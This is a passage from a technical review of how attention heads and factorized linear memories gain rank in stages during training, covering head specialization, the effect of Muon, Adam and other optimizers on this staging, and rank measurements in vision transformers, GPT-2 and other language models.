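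Assuming diagonal weights simplifies the analysis, but it also limits what the layer can store. With one-hot embeddings, a diagonal output-value product can link each token only to itself, so it can't associate Japan with Tokyo. The assumption also fixes the singular directions in advance, whereas with a full matrix, training has to find them. The theorem is therefore strong evidence that attention and depth are compatible with stagewise growth, but weaker evidence about how a head stores facts. The same paper measured rank in ordinary vision and language transformers, where none of these restrictions apply.

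### One head at a time

With several heads, the number of active heads can grow as well as the rank of each head's product. Zhang and colleagues show that when linear attention is trained from small weights, the heads can become active one after another. The mechanism differs from the one that increases rank in a factorized memory.

Each head's output contains a key, a query and a value factor, and the gradient with respect to each factor contains the other two. A simple model of this is $dv/dt = v^2$, where $v$ is the size of a head. If two heads start at 0.010 and 0.008, the larger reaches 1 by time 99, while the smaller reaches only 0.038. Their ratio grows from 1.25 to 26, whereas under exponential growth it would stay at 1.25. Small random differences between the heads therefore determine which one leaves the origin first, and the others are still tiny when it does.

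In a linear network, by contrast, all hidden units grow together along the strongest singular direction of the data. This difference leads to predictions that Zhang and colleagues checked in simulations:

- Adding heads shortens the plateaus in linear attention, because the starting sizes of neighbouring heads in the ranking are closer together. Widening a linear network has little effect once it is wide enough.
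- Making all strengths in the data equal shortens the plateaus in linear attention but doesn't remove any, unlike in a linear network.

The argument about heads is rigorous only for the simplified equations near the origin, with a scalar output and squared loss. For later saddles, Zhang and colleagues rely on similar reasoning and simulations.

The random initialization determines which head becomes active, but the data can still determine what that head learns. *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization* (Gangavarapu, Li and colleagues, 2026) summarizes a 2025 analysis by Zhang and others of a task in which the model infers a rule from examples in its input. Each sequence contains pairs $(x, y)$, where $y$ is the inner product of $x$ and a hidden vector, followed by a new $x$ whose $y$ the model must predict. If each head's key-query product has rank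 one, the active head learns the direction in which the inputs vary most, excluding directions that earlier heads have learned. Each drop in the loss corresponds to one head learning one direction.

For long sequences, the equations near the origin show why the two effects can coexist. Let $v$ be a head's value weight, and let $k_j$ and $q_j$ be its key and query components along direction $j$, in which the inputs have variance $\lambda_j$. Then

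$$\frac{dv}{dt} = \sum_j \lambda_j^2\,k_jq_j, \qquad \frac{dk_j}{dt} = \lambda_j^2\,v\,q_j, \qquad \frac{dq_j}{dt} = \lambda_j^2\,v\,k_j .$$

All directions within a head share the same $v$, so they compete like the modes of a two-factor product, and the direction with the largest variance outgrows the others if $\alpha$ is small. For variances of 1 and 0.5 and $\alpha = 0.001$, the weaker direction is only about 0.006 in size when the stronger one reaches ordinary size. Different heads have different values of $v$, and competition between heads involves all three factors.

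### Rank inside a head

These equations also suggest that when a head's key-query product has room for more than one direction, learning the first speeds up the rest. By then $v$ is no longer small, so the remaining directions in that head grow exponentially at the rate $\lambda_j^2v$. In the example, the direction with variance 0.5 needs about 20 more units of time. A new head that starts from 0.001 would need roughly 4,000, because its value weight is still tiny. The active head should therefore use all its available rank before another head learns a direction, with short plateaus between directions and long ones between heads.

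Merging the key and query matrices into one removes this sequence. Zhang and colleagues note that a single head can then represent the whole solution, so training has no solutions with fewer heads to pass through. In this task the value weight is a single number, so its product with the merged matrix has only one mode, however many directions that matrix contains.

### Heads that start on the same pattern

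With softmax attention, every head contributes to the output from the start, and the heads can at first duplicate one another. In *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers*, Yüksel, Alvarez Lucendo and Flammarion (2026) trained one-layer transformers on sequences in which each token depends on the previous 12. These 12 positions form three groups of four, and each group affects the next token through its own matrix. In the main experiment, the nearest group has the strongest effect and the farthest has the weakest.

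The three heads did not divide the work at first:

| Training step | Where the heads attended |
|---|---|
| 0 | Evenly over all positions |
| 60 | All three mainly to the strongest group |
| 300 | Two to the strongest group, one to the second |
| 1,000 | Each to a different group |

The predictions went through the same sequence, first resembling those of a transformer with access to only the last four tokens, then the last eight, and finally all 12. The model thus learned in the same stage which tokens to attend to and how to use their information.

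Yüksel and colleagues explain this with a simpler regression task in which each group is one position. Head $k$ has a value matrix $V_k$ and a vector $s_k$ of attention weights that depend only on position. With uncorrelated inputs and the squared loss, training minimizes

$$\tfrac12\,\Big\lVert \sum_k m_k\,V_k^*\otimes s_k^* - \sum_k V_k\otimes s_k\Big\rVert^2,$$

up to a constant. The starred quantities describe the true groups, $m_k$ is the strength of group $k$, and $V\otimes s$ contains every product of an entry of $V$ and an entry of $s$.

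They call this a tensor factorization. Writing each $V_k$ as one long column turns the factorization into a factorized memory whose inner width is the number of heads and in which every $s_k$ must come from a softmax. If the true value matrices are perpendicular, the target's singular values are the strengths $m_k$. The factorized memory has rank one when all heads share one pattern and gains rank when a head switches to another, so specialization among heads is a form of rank growth.

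Yüksel and colleagues prove that if all heads start out identical and slightly favour the strongest group, the heads converge to that group's pattern and each contribute an equal share of its strength. Heads that differ by $\varepsilon$ at the start stay close to this shared path for a time at least proportional to $\ln(1/\varepsilon)$. Identical heads never separate, because they always get the same gradient. In the experiments, a model whose heads started out identical never learned more than one pattern.

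A head is slow to leave the shared pattern partly because its softmax has saturated. Moving attention between two positions is about 640 times slower at weights of 0.99 and 0.01 than at equal weights, for the same difference in gradient. The head's value matrix therefore changes first. While the head still attends to the old position, its new values add an error, which the other heads cancel by learning the opposite values. The error and its correction fade as the head's attention moves. Yüksel and colleagues found the same opposing values in a simplified transformer trained on the original task. This supports the theory more specifically than the stages alone do.

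They prove that the departing head reaches the second pattern under an approximation in which the other heads adjust immediately. The proof also assumes a suitable small push in that direction, and doesn't show that training always supplies one. In each phase, the full equations stay close to an idealized version for a limited time.

The relative strengths of the groups control how clearly the stages separate. When each group was 1.5 times as strong as the next, the loss fell in three distinct steps, and at a ratio of 1.3 the steps partly merged. With equal strengths, the model learned one pattern first and then the other two together. An ordinary factorized memory would learn three equal modes in one step, but here the heads begin on a shared pattern. The amount of data also mattered. With 600 training sequences, the model gave little attention to the weakest group even after it began to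 overfit.

These stages need not appear as small steps in the rank of a head's key-query product. In the solution that Yüksel and colleagues write down, each position has a one-hot vector, and the product needs one entry per position, all equal, to attend a fixed number of places back. For 100 positions, this single attention pattern takes a matrix of rank 100 with equal singular values. Smoother position vectors can produce the same pattern with fewer directions. Replacing the factorized product with a single trained matrix left the stages largely unchanged, so the factorization doesn't cause them. A head can therefore learn one pattern in one stage while its key-query product gains many directions, and the rank alone isn't enough to determine how many patterns the head has learned.

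## How Muon and Adam change the stages

Gradient descent learns modes in stages because each factor's update is multiplied by the other factor, so modes grow slowly while they are small. An optimizer that rescales its updates can remove this slowdown. Most language model developers use such an optimizer, usually Adam, which rescales each weight's update separately. Muon, introduced in 2024, rescales the update of each weight matrix as a whole. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) lists DeepSeek-V4 among the models trained with Muon.

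Muon starts from the gradient of one weight matrix, averaged over recent steps (momentum), and computes its singular value decomposition $\sum_i g_i\,u_i v_i^\top$. It then sets every nonzero $g_i$ to one and moves the weights by

$$-\eta\sum_i u_i v_i^\top ,$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. If the gradient has singular values 0.004, 0.002 and 0.001, the weights move by the same amount in all three directions. Computing the exact decomposition at every step would be slow, so Muon approximates the result with a few matrix multiplications, called Newton-Schulz iterations. Spectral gradient flow is the small-step limit with exact decompositions and no momentum.

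### One speed for every mode

Suppose that the factors are already aligned with the target, so that $P = \sum_k p_k\,a_k r_k^\top$ and $Q = \sum_k q_k\,b_k r_k^\top$ with perpendicular inner directions $r_k$. Gradient flow would move $P$ by

$$RQ = \sum_k (\sigma_k - p_kq_k)\,q_k\;a_k r_k^\top .$$

This sum is already a singular value decomposition, and the small factor $q_k$ in its singular values causes the long wait near the origin. Spectral gradient flow sets these singular values to one, and does the same for $Q$. As long as the mode is below its target strength,

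$$\frac{dp_k}{dt} = \frac{dq_k}{dt} = 1, \qquad s_k(t) = (\alpha+t)^2 \approx t^2 ,$$

if both lengths start at $\alpha$. Mode $k$ stops growing at $t \approx \sqrt{\sigma_k}$. For strengths 4, 2 and 1, that is at times 2, 1.41 and 1, so the weakest mode finishes first.

| Time | Learned strengths | Loss | Stable rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 8.84 | 3 |
| 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 5 | 3 |
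| 1.41 | 2, 2, 1 | 2 | 2.25 |
| 2 | 4, 2, 1 | 0 | 1.31 |

The loss does not plateau between modes. Learning also starts without a long delay, because a mode takes about 0.1 units of time to reach a strength of 0.01 whether $\alpha$ is $10^{-3}$ or $10^{-6}$. The stable rank of this memory approaches 1.31 from above, whereas under gradient flow it dropped to almost 1 before climbing to that value.

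The two time scales aren't directly comparable, because the same step size moves the weights by different amounts, but the ratios between learning times within each flow are. With a starting strength of $10^{-6}$, gradient flow takes 3.6 times as long to half-learn the weakest mode as the strongest. Under spectral gradient flow, the weakest mode takes half as long as the strongest.

Under spectral gradient flow, the memory at time $t$ is the target $M^*$ with every singular value above $t^2$ reduced to $t^2$. This is the closest matrix to $M^*$ whose largest singular value is at most $t^2$. Gradient flow from a small start passes near the best approximations of limited rank. Both methods therefore solve a series of restricted problems, but spectral gradient flow limits the strength of the modes instead of their number.

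The memory of four countries and their capitals, whose modes have strengths 1.7, 1.3, 0.5 and 0.5, shows the difference. Four modes of equal strength add up to a multiple of the identity matrix, so the memory begins by linking each country only to its own capital. The table shows the scores for the query "Norway".

| Time | Oslo | Copenhagen | Madrid | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.71 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 1.04 |
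| 1.14 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.08 |
| 1.30 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0 |

Gradient flow learned the regions first and left Oslo and Copenhagen almost tied for most of training. Spectral gradient flow gets the capital right from the start and learns what the countries have in common last. Its learning speed also doesn't depend on how common each fact is. For example, it finishes learning three separate facts of strength 1 at time 1, even though their frequencies are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

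### Random starts, noise and narrow memories

Rhee and colleagues derive the same growth law and compare it with simulations. One of their targets was a 32 × 32 matrix with strengths 10, 5, 3.33 and so on, down to 0.31. With a step size of 0.005, the formula predicts that the weakest mode finishes near step 110 and the strongest near step 630. In the simulation, the singular values rose together and levelled off in order from weakest to strongest, whereas gradient descent on the same target learned the strongest modes first.

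That run began from small random weights, so the factors first had to align. For a single mode in a wide memory, the early equations are

$$\frac{d\mathbf p}{dt} = \frac{\mathbf q}{\lVert\mathbf q\rVert}, \qquad \frac{d\mathbf q}{dt} = \frac{\mathbf p}{\lVert\mathbf p\rVert}.$$

Each vector moves parallel to the other, so the area of the parallelogram they span stays constant. As both vectors grow longer, the angle between them must shrink, and its squared sine falls like $1/t^4$. When the vectors are ten times their starting length, the squared sine is about 10,000 times smaller than at the start. With $\alpha = 0.001$, the mode's strength at that point is still only about 0.0001.

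Muon favors the stronger modes when the memory is narrow. With inner width 1, the gradient of each factor is a single column. Muon scales this column to length one but can't equalize the directions within it, so the strongest direction still dominates. For strengths 4 and 2 and $\alpha = 0.001$, the component along the weaker mode is about 0.03 when the stronger one reaches 1. A memory of width $d$ therefore tends to select the $d$ strongest modes early and then grow them at equal speed.

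The selection is slow if the last mode that fits is barely stronger than the first that doesn't. For strengths proportional to $1/k$ and a width of 16, the theory of Rhee and colleagues predicts that the remaining misalignment shrinks only as $t^{-0.12}$. Their simulations came closer to this prediction as the initialization got smaller. They support these results with small solvable cases and simulations but don't give a general proof.

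Real training also has finite steps and noisy gradients. Muon's steps don't shrink near the target, so at a constant step size the factors keep overshooting and oscillating around $\sqrt{\sigma_k}$. Halving the step size at every step removes the oscillation. Noise matters more for the stages, because Muon amplifies weak noise as readily as a weak signal. When Rhee and colleagues estimated each gradient from four random measurements and used no momentum, the weakest modes stalled near zero. The eight smallest singular values of $P$ averaged 0.05 at the end, compared with 0.61 without noise. Adding momentum raised the average to 0.70. Muon's equal treatment of modes therefore depends on averaging gradients, which spectral gradient flow leaves out.

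### Optimizers compared on one target

Sabanayagam and Lucey (2026), in *Optimizer Geometry Sets the Pace*, put several optimizers into a single framework. If the factors are balanced and aligned, each optimizer gives one equation per mode. For a product of two matrices and a mode below its target, the equations are:

| Optimizer | Growth rate of $s$ |
|---|---|
| Gradient descent | $2s(\sigma - s)$ |
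| Muon | $2\sqrt{s}$ |
| Adam without memory of past gradients | $2\sqrt{s}\,\dfrac{g}{g+\epsilon}$, with $g = (\sigma-s)\sqrt{s}$ |
| K-FAC without damping | $2(\sigma - s)$ |

Here $g$ is the gradient for one factor, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that keeps Adam from dividing by zero. When $g$ is much larger than $\epsilon$, Adam's equation is the same as Muon's. When $g$ is much smaller, Adam's equation is the gradient descent equation sped up by a factor of $1/\epsilon$, and the strong modes are again learned first. Adam therefore shortens the delays between modes, and $\epsilon$ determines how much of the staging remains.

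Under K-FAC, an older method that corrects for the curvature of the loss, the product of the factors follows the equation of a single unfactorized matrix at twice the speed. In theory this completely removes the effect of factorization, but in practice K-FAC needs a damping constant, which makes the smallest modes grow slowly again. Shampoo, which rescales updates using all past gradients, behaves like gradient descent at first and then lets the weaker modes catch up.

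The main experiment used a product of four matrices and a 16 × 16 target with eight modes, with strengths 1, 0.8, 0.6, 0.45, 0.32, 0.24, 0.18 and 0.12. Gradient descent learned the modes one after another. Adam, run with $\epsilon = 0.02$ and no momentum, shortened the delays between modes. Under Muon, the modes grew almost together until each reached its target. The three optimizers differed in the same way with products of two and eight matrices.

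Sabanayagam and Lucey measured stable rank and effective rank, which is the exponential of the entropy of the singular values after scaling them to sum to one. Gradient descent kept the product at a low rank for longest. Adam added weak modes much earlier, and Muon spread strength across the modes even faster. The ranks then converged because all the optimizers were fitting the same target, which has a stable rank of 2.41 and an effective rank of 6.6.

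For example, if the eight modes in the two-matrix equations start at 0.001, the stable rank when the strongest mode is half learned is 1.16 under gradient flow and 4.64 under spectral gradient flow.

Muon grows modes quickly, but it also removes unwanted ones. Sabanayagam and Lucey also started some modes at a strength of 0.2 with a target of zero. For two matrices, gradient flow needs about 500 units of time to shrink such a mode to 0.001, but only 3.5 to grow a mode from 0.001 to half its target strength of 1. Spectral gradient flow takes 0.42 and 0.68, respectively. It removes an unwanted mode completely in finite time, which gradient flow never does.

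The equations assume that the matrices start aligned with the target, but the pattern also appeared without this alignment. In a regression problem with 64 input dimensions and only 32 examples, four unaligned matrices again learned in sequence under gradient descent and much closer to simultaneously under Muon.

This does not settle which optimizer is faster in practice. In *Reassessing Muon for Matrix Factorization*, Parviz, Mishne and Cloninger (2026) tuned each method carefully and found that Muon did not consistently outperform AdamW, a common variant of Adam, on low-rank factorization. Several of Muon's reported advantages depended on the choice of settings.

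### Subjects and relations under spectral updates

In the factual-recall task with $S$ subjects and $R$ relations, gradient flow took about $\sqrt{S/R}$ times as long to learn the subjects as the relations. Li, Di and colleagues show that spectral gradient flow brings this ratio close to one.

Most of the change comes from the output-value matrix. Its gradient contains one block of directions for subjects and a larger block for relations. Spectral gradient flow moves along both blocks at the same speed, so the outputs of every subject and relation grow like $t$. With 64 subjects and 16 relations, all 78 directions appear together, whereas gradient flow added the 15 relation directions first and then the 63 subject directions.

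The key-query gradient has rank one, so rescaling changes only its length. Early in training, the attention weight of each subject then grows at a rate of about $1/\sqrt{2S}$ and that of each relation at about $1/\sqrt{2R}$. Multiplying attention by output gives the lead that each part adds to its own answers:

$$\ell_S \approx \ell_R \approx \frac{t^2}{\sqrt{2SR}} .$$

The two leads grow equally fast, but subjects need a slightly larger lead because there are more subjects to tell apart. When the full equations are solved from the same start as before, the relation part reaches 50% accuracy near time 11 and the subject part near time 13, compared with 840 and 1,590 under gradient flow. When the relation part is half learned, the subject part is already about 25% accurate.

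Spectral gradient flow also avoids most of the slowdown near perfect accuracy. The time it needs to reduce the error to $\delta$ grows with a power of $\ln(1/\delta)$ instead of with $1/\delta$, because its updates don't shrink with the gradient. Li, Di and colleagues found similar scaling with random batches, momentum and Newton-Schulz iterations.

When a model learns to infer a linear rule from examples, gradient flow trains one attention head at a time, but Dragutinović and colleagues show that spectral gradient flow trains all the heads together if each starts aligned with its own input direction. Each head's key, query and value weights grow like $t$, so their product grows like $t^3$. For long sequences, this product must reach $1/\lambda$ in a direction with variance $\lambda$, which takes a time of $\lambda^{-1/3}$. For variances of 1 and 0.5, the times are 1 and 1.26.

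### Adam's order depends on the coordinates

Sign gradient flow is a common idealization of Adam in which every weight moves at the same speed, in a direction set by the sign of its gradient. This resembles Muon's rule, but it acts on matrix entries instead of singular directions, and the entries depend on the choice of coordinates.

The Norway and Denmark example shows how much this can matter, even in a single matrix that starts at zero. The target has 1 on the diagonal and 0.5 elsewhere. With one-hot vectors, every entry of the gradient is positive, so all four entries grow at the same rate. Oslo and Copenhagen stay tied for both countries until time 0.5, when the off-diagonal entries reach their targets. Rotating the vectors so that each coordinate axis matches one mode makes the target diagonal, with entries 1.5 and 0.5. Both modes then grow at the same rate, and the memory distinguishes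 the capitals immediately. The rotation doesn't change the facts or their overlaps, and it doesn't affect gradient flow or spectral gradient flow.

Li, Di and colleagues worked out the consequences for factual recall. They represented subjects, relations and answers as either one-hot vectors or columns of a Hadamard matrix, scaled to length one. The table shows the time to learn subjects divided by the time to learn relations, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. A value below one means that subjects are learned first.

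| Subjects | Relations | Answers | Ratio | $S=64$, $R=16$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hadamard | One-hot | Hadamard | $\sqrt R$ | 4 |
| One-hot | One-hot | Hadamard | $\sqrt{R/S}$ | 0.5 |
| One-hot | Hadamard | Hadamard | $1/\sqrt S$ | 0.125 |
| The other five combinations | | | 1 | 1 |

Part of the reason is how the head learns to attend to subjects. The gradient pushes attention towards all subjects at once, along the sum of their vectors. With one-hot vectors, this sum has one nonzero entry per subject, and each grows at full speed. The sum of the Hadamard vectors has a single nonzero entry, so the growth of that entry is spread over all $S$ subjects, and each subject's attention weight grows $\sqrt S$ times more slowly.

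This limits what Sabanayagam and Lucey's comparison can establish about Adam. Their theory and main experiment used coordinates that matched the modes, so Adam acted on each mode separately. Adam still compressed the delays in the regression experiment, where the coordinates did not match, but sign gradient flow shows that this is not guaranteed.

Li, Di and colleagues also trained Pythia, a language model with 35 million parameters, on six attributes of 8,192 fictional people. Under stochastic gradient descent (SGD), errors about the person barely fell before step 10,000. They fell much earlier under Muon, with AdamW in between. After step 30,000, all three optimizers reached similar accuracy. Errors about the attribute stayed much smaller than errors about the person with every optimizer, so Muon did not make the two equally easy to learn. The experiment tracked errors but did not track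 singular values.

### Whether losing the stages helps

Muon's best-supported benefit is in learning rare facts, but most of the evidence comes from a single unfactorized matrix. *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* finds that Muon learns rare associations more effectively in this setting than Adam, whose results depend on the embeddings. If the embeddings are perpendicular, Muon removes the frequency weights from the gradient. This advantage doesn't depend on incremental rank growth, because a single matrix has no plateaus to skip.

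Dragutinović and colleagues looked for cases where learning everything at once does harm. In their routing task, a linear network receives one of four numbers through one of seven input channels and must produce the matching vector on one of seven output channels. Each input channel represents the numbers differently, and all of them share a 64 × 64 hidden layer. Training covered only 14 of the 49 combinations of channels. Under SGD, the hidden layer ended with a rank of about 4, enough for the four numbers, and the network also handled the combinations left out of training. Under spectral updates, it fitted the training combinations equally well but failed on most others, and its hidden layer had a much higher effective rank. Directions that serve every channel are probably stronger than those that serve one combination, so gradient descent would learn the shared solution first and could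 fit the training data without the rest.

The regression experiment by Sabanayagam and Lucey seems to contradict this. It also had many perfect solutions, yet all the optimizers ended with nearly the same singular values. This may be because gradient descent and Muon both update the first matrix only along directions present in the 32 training inputs, which leaves them little room to differ. The routing network has to combine parts learned from different pairs, so the path taken during training matters more.

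In a second test, a two-layer transformer continued sequences that counted in fixed steps around a circle of eight numbers. It was trained on steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 and −3, then tested on a step of −2. With SGD, the model predicted the −2 sequences almost as well as those with a step of 2, and relied mainly on one head. With Muon, it predicted the −2 sequences poorly and used the two heads more equally.

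Learning stronger patterns first helps only if those patterns are the ones that generalize. Dragutinović and colleagues trained a convolutional network on images of handwritten digits with an added pixel whose position indicated the correct label. When the pixel was faint, SGD relied on the digit's shape for longer and reached higher accuracy on images without the pixel, while Muon learned both cues early. When the pixel was bright enough to be the stronger cue, SGD learned it first and Muon did better.

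A high rank also doesn't indicate the same thing in every study. *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam* (2026) proves that, in its model, Muon's scores have a higher effective rank than Adam's at every level of loss. In the routing task, however, a high rank accompanied memorization. Li, Di and colleagues consider their results compatible with the routing experiment, because recalling facts from the training distribution requires both the subject and the relation, while the routing task tests combinations absent from training.

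The experiments that show this harm are small and were designed to expose it. In further experiments by Dragutinović and colleagues, changing the order of the training data did not repair Muon's failures, but controlling the order in which the weights learned helped. They also note that researchers don't yet know how to train large models stably with SGD, so returning to SGD is not a practical way to restore the stages.

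## Rank growth measured in trained transformers

Large transformers usually train with Adam or Muon, start from weights that aren't tiny, and learn from data with a long tail of weak patterns. Each of these can make the stages seen in small factorized memories less distinct. Several groups have measured rank in real transformers during training, and their results vary with the matrix and the measure of rank they chose.

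### What a match would look like

If a transformer follows the theory, the singular values of a head's key-query or output-value product should rise at separate times. Those for stronger patterns in the data should rise first, and each rise should coincide with a drop in the loss. A smaller initialization should lengthen the gaps between rises.

The singular values of the word2vec model trained on Wikipedia closely matched curves computed from the data, in both timing and order. The order is much harder to check in a transformer, because the matrix that drives the growth of one attention head depends on every other layer and changes while those layers train.

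Most studies instead summarize each matrix with a single number, often its stable rank. A slowly rising stable rank is weak evidence of incremental rank growth, because a memory without any factorization can produce it. For example, when a single matrix that starts at zero stores the three facts with frequencies 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, each fact has strength $1-e^{-p_x t}$. The stable rank rises from 1.52 at the start to 1.78 at time 2, and approaches 3 without a jump. In a factorized memory that starts at $s_0 = 10^{-6}$, the stable rank of the change since initialization also begins at 1.52 and ends at 3, but in between it dips almost to 1 and then climbs in two separate steps.

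Stable rank can also miss weak directions. *Spectral Weight Decay* (2026) uses effective rank, the entropy-based measure, because one dominant singular value can keep the stable rank near one while many other directions are active. For example, a matrix with one singular value of 10 and 99 of 1 has a stable rank of 2 and an effective rank of 88.

### Attention products in vision transformers and GPT-2

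Boix-Adserà and colleagues, who proved the theorem about diagonal weights, also measured rank in ordinary transformers. They trained vision transformers, which treat patches of an image as tokens, on the image datasets CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. They also trained the language model GPT-2 for three epochs on Wikitext-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. All layers were trainable, and the main experiments used Adam, cross-entropy loss and default initial weights.

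Default initial weights already have a high rank. A CIFAR head in these experiments has width 128 and reads vectors of length 512. For random factors of that shape, random matrix theory gives the key-query product a stable rank of about 41. The researchers therefore subtracted the starting value and measured the change,

$$\Delta(t) = W_K^\top W_Q\,(t) - W_K^\top W_Q\,(0),$$

and did the same for the output-value product. (The paper's definition of a head and the caption of its GPT-2 plot both pair the value matrix with the output matrix. No head multiplies its value matrix by its query matrix.)

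The stable rank of the change rose gradually and stayed low compared with that of the initial product. It rose more on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10. Vision transformers trained with SGD on the CIFAR datasets showed a similar gradual rise, so the rise doesn't require Adam. The paper plots the ranks but doesn't include a table of values.

These curves average over all the heads in a layer, which can hide steps. If eight heads each gain a second, equally strong direction at a different time, the mean stable rank climbs from 1 to 2 in eight small steps, which looks much like smooth growth in every head. The paper also plots individual singular values for a few heads, but it doesn't compare their rises with drops in the loss or with an order predicted from the data.

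Boix-Adserà and colleagues trained a vision transformer with six layers and eight heads per layer on CIFAR-10, using Adam. They varied the initialization scale by multiplying all initial weights, except those in the map that turns image patches into vectors, by a common factor. In a randomly chosen head in the second layer, directions emerged incrementally at every scale. The pattern was clearer with smaller initial weights, which also led to a lower final stable rank for the change from initialization in the three layers they compared.

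This result supports the mechanism because the experiment changed the quantity that should control the stages. It also suggests that the default scale is too large for the stages to separate cleanly. If the initial entries have a typical size of $1/\sqrt{512} \approx 0.044$, the earlier estimate $d\alpha^2/2$ gives each mode a starting strength of about 0.125. Modes of strength 4, 2 and 1 separate only when that value is below about 0.0007. This comparison is rough because the strengths of a real head's target are unknown.

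### InRank and the feedforward layers

*InRank* also studies the change since initialization and gives a theorem for it. If the factors start aligned with the target's modes, the change in mode $k$ is $s_k(t) - s_0$, the usual logistic curve minus its starting value. This requires the input and output patterns to match the target from the start, which random weights don't do. Only the rotation of the inner space is arbitrary, though the paper describes the result as covering any orthogonal initialization. Subtracting $s_0$ doesn't change the timing, so rises that overlap at a large initialization still overlap.

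The paper then turns the idea into a training method for the feedforward (MLP) layers of GPT-2. The method freezes each initial weight matrix and adds a trainable product of two narrow matrices to it. The product starts at rank 2, and the method adds columns whenever the current rank explains less than 90% of the variation among the leading singular values. The efficient version used for the table below adds columns only in the first of 100 epochs and then fixes the rank. Perplexity is the exponential of the cross-entropy loss, so lower values are better.

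| Model | Full rank | Average rank chosen | Perplexity at full rank | Perplexity with InRank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 768 | 254 | 19.3 | 19.6 |
| GPT-2 medium | 1,024 | 286 | 20.6 | 20.2 |
| GPT-2 large | 1,280 | 312 | 20.9 | 20.4 |

According to the paper, the rank rises mostly early in training and then stays fairly stable. Its plots of the rank cover only the first 5% of training.

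The method could cause part of this early rise, because it starts at rank 2 and has to grow to fit the spectrum the gradients produce. It also never removes columns, and lowering its threshold from 90% to 80% reduces the small model's final rank from 254 to 152 and raises perplexity from 19.6 to 20.2. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a change of limited rank is enough for these layers, but it doesn't show that ordinary training adds directions one at a time.

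In *InRank*'s plots of ordinary transformer training, a few directions dominated the changes in the feedforward layers, but all the singular values rose above zero in the attention layers. This is compatible with the low stable ranks that Boix-Adserà and colleagues found in attention, because a matrix can have a small stable rank while all its singular values are positive. The measurements also differ, because *InRank* measures single weight matrices and Boix-Adserà and colleagues measure products of them.

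Shallow GRU and LSTM recurrent networks behaved like the attention layers. A four-layer GRU and a six-layer LSTM did favour a few directions, but they generalized worse than the shallow versions. When the researchers lowered the GRU's learning rate or enlarged its batches to restore normal performance, the low-rank pattern became unclear again. A low-rank change is therefore not a reliable sign that training is going well.

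### Full-rank weights with a low-rank change

Many measurements find that trained weight matrices have full rank. *How Large Language Models Get Stuck* (2026) tracked the query, key, value and output matrices of a 12-layer transformer over 30,000 steps, and no matrix's smallest singular value fell to zero. Full rank is compatible with a low-rank change during training, because the trained weights are the sum of the initial weights and the change. Random initial weights have full rank, and adding a matrix of rank $r$ can lower the rank by at most $r$.

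A random 512 × 512 matrix shows how differently the two quantities can behave. If its entries have typical size $1/\sqrt{512}$, its singular values range from about 0 to 2 and its stable rank is about 128. In this example, training then adds random directions of strength 10, which are nearly perpendicular to one another.

| Directions added | Stable rank of the change | Stable rank of the weights |
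|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 128 |
| 1 | 1 | 6 |
| 10 | 10 | 15 |

The stable rank of the weights drops steeply when the first direction appears, because that direction is much stronger than the random background, and rises again as more directions appear. The stable rank of the weights can therefore fall while the rank of their change grows, so measuring only the weights can't rule out incremental growth.

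The same distinction matters for factors and products. If the changes in a head's key and query matrices each have rank $r$, the change in their product has rank at most $2r$, even though the initial factors have full rank. *An Overview of Low-Rank Structures in the Training and Adaptation* (2025) describes a similar result for deep linear networks that learn a target of rank $r$. Without weight decay, gradient descent changes only $2r$ singular values and their vectors in each weight matrix, and the rest stay as they were at random initialization.

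### Language models that lose and gain rank

The closest match in language-model pretraining is *Small Initialization Matters for Large Language Models* (2026). Hang, Yao and colleagues drew each initial weight with standard deviation $n^{-\gamma}$, where $n$ is the number of inputs to the matrix. The usual choice, $\gamma = 0.5$, gives 0.022 for 2,048 inputs, while $\gamma = 1$ gives 0.0005. In the linear networks that Jacot and colleagues studied, $\gamma = 0.5$ is the boundary between large and small initializations, so $\gamma = 1$ is small.

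With $\gamma = 1$, the stable ranks of the query matrix and one feedforward matrix in the first layer dropped steeply at the start and then climbed. The rows of these matrices first lined up in a few blocks and later diversified. With $\gamma = 0.5$, the stable rank started high and declined slowly, and the rows never lined up in blocks.

A factorized memory would produce the same drop and climb. The experiment also changed the initialization scale, which makes it better evidence than a single curve. But stable rank can't show whether directions joined one at a time, and the study measured only the query matrix, not the key-query product. In a balanced factorized memory, each factor's singular values are the square roots of the product's, so each factor has a higher stable rank than the product. For modes of strength 4, 2 and 1, the stable rank is 1.75 for each factor and 1.31 for the product.

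Standard components can weaken the effect of a small initialization. Normalization layers rescale each token's vector, but they also add a small constant, which dominates when the vectors are tiny. At 1.5 billion parameters, the smaller initialization at first lowered the validation loss by only 0.003. Its advantage grew when Hang and colleagues reduced the normalization constant and added gates to the attention heads. Making the initial weights smaller still, with $\gamma$ above 1, made the models worse, which limits how far a developer can shrink the weights to get cleaner stages.

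Other studies find that rank mostly falls. In *Logic Before Language* (2026), the stable rank of attention weights drops sharply early in language pretraining and then levels off. When the researchers first trained models on formal logical derivations, stable rank fell throughout that stage, whereas on other symbolic data it fell only in the first steps. Since the measurements include the random initial weights, the early drop may come from a few strong directions outgrowing them.

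The spectra of different matrices in one model can also change on different schedules. In *A Controlled Study of Attention-Only Transformers*, Ndubuaku, Mosoyan and colleagues (2026) trained small language models with and without feedforward layers on up to 105 billion tokens. The spectra of the query and key matrices settled within the first quarter of training. The matrices that write content kept gaining stable rank through the long middle stretch of training, when the learning rate was constant. In the models without feedforward layers, this growth shifted to the attention output matrix.

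Models without feedforward layers did worse when the answer had to come from the weights rather than the context. This is some evidence that the continuing rank growth stores associations. It doesn't show that rank grows in single steps, especially since the main runs used Muon. Under Muon, the stable rank of a simple factorized memory falls towards its final value, so the growth in these models probably has a different cause.

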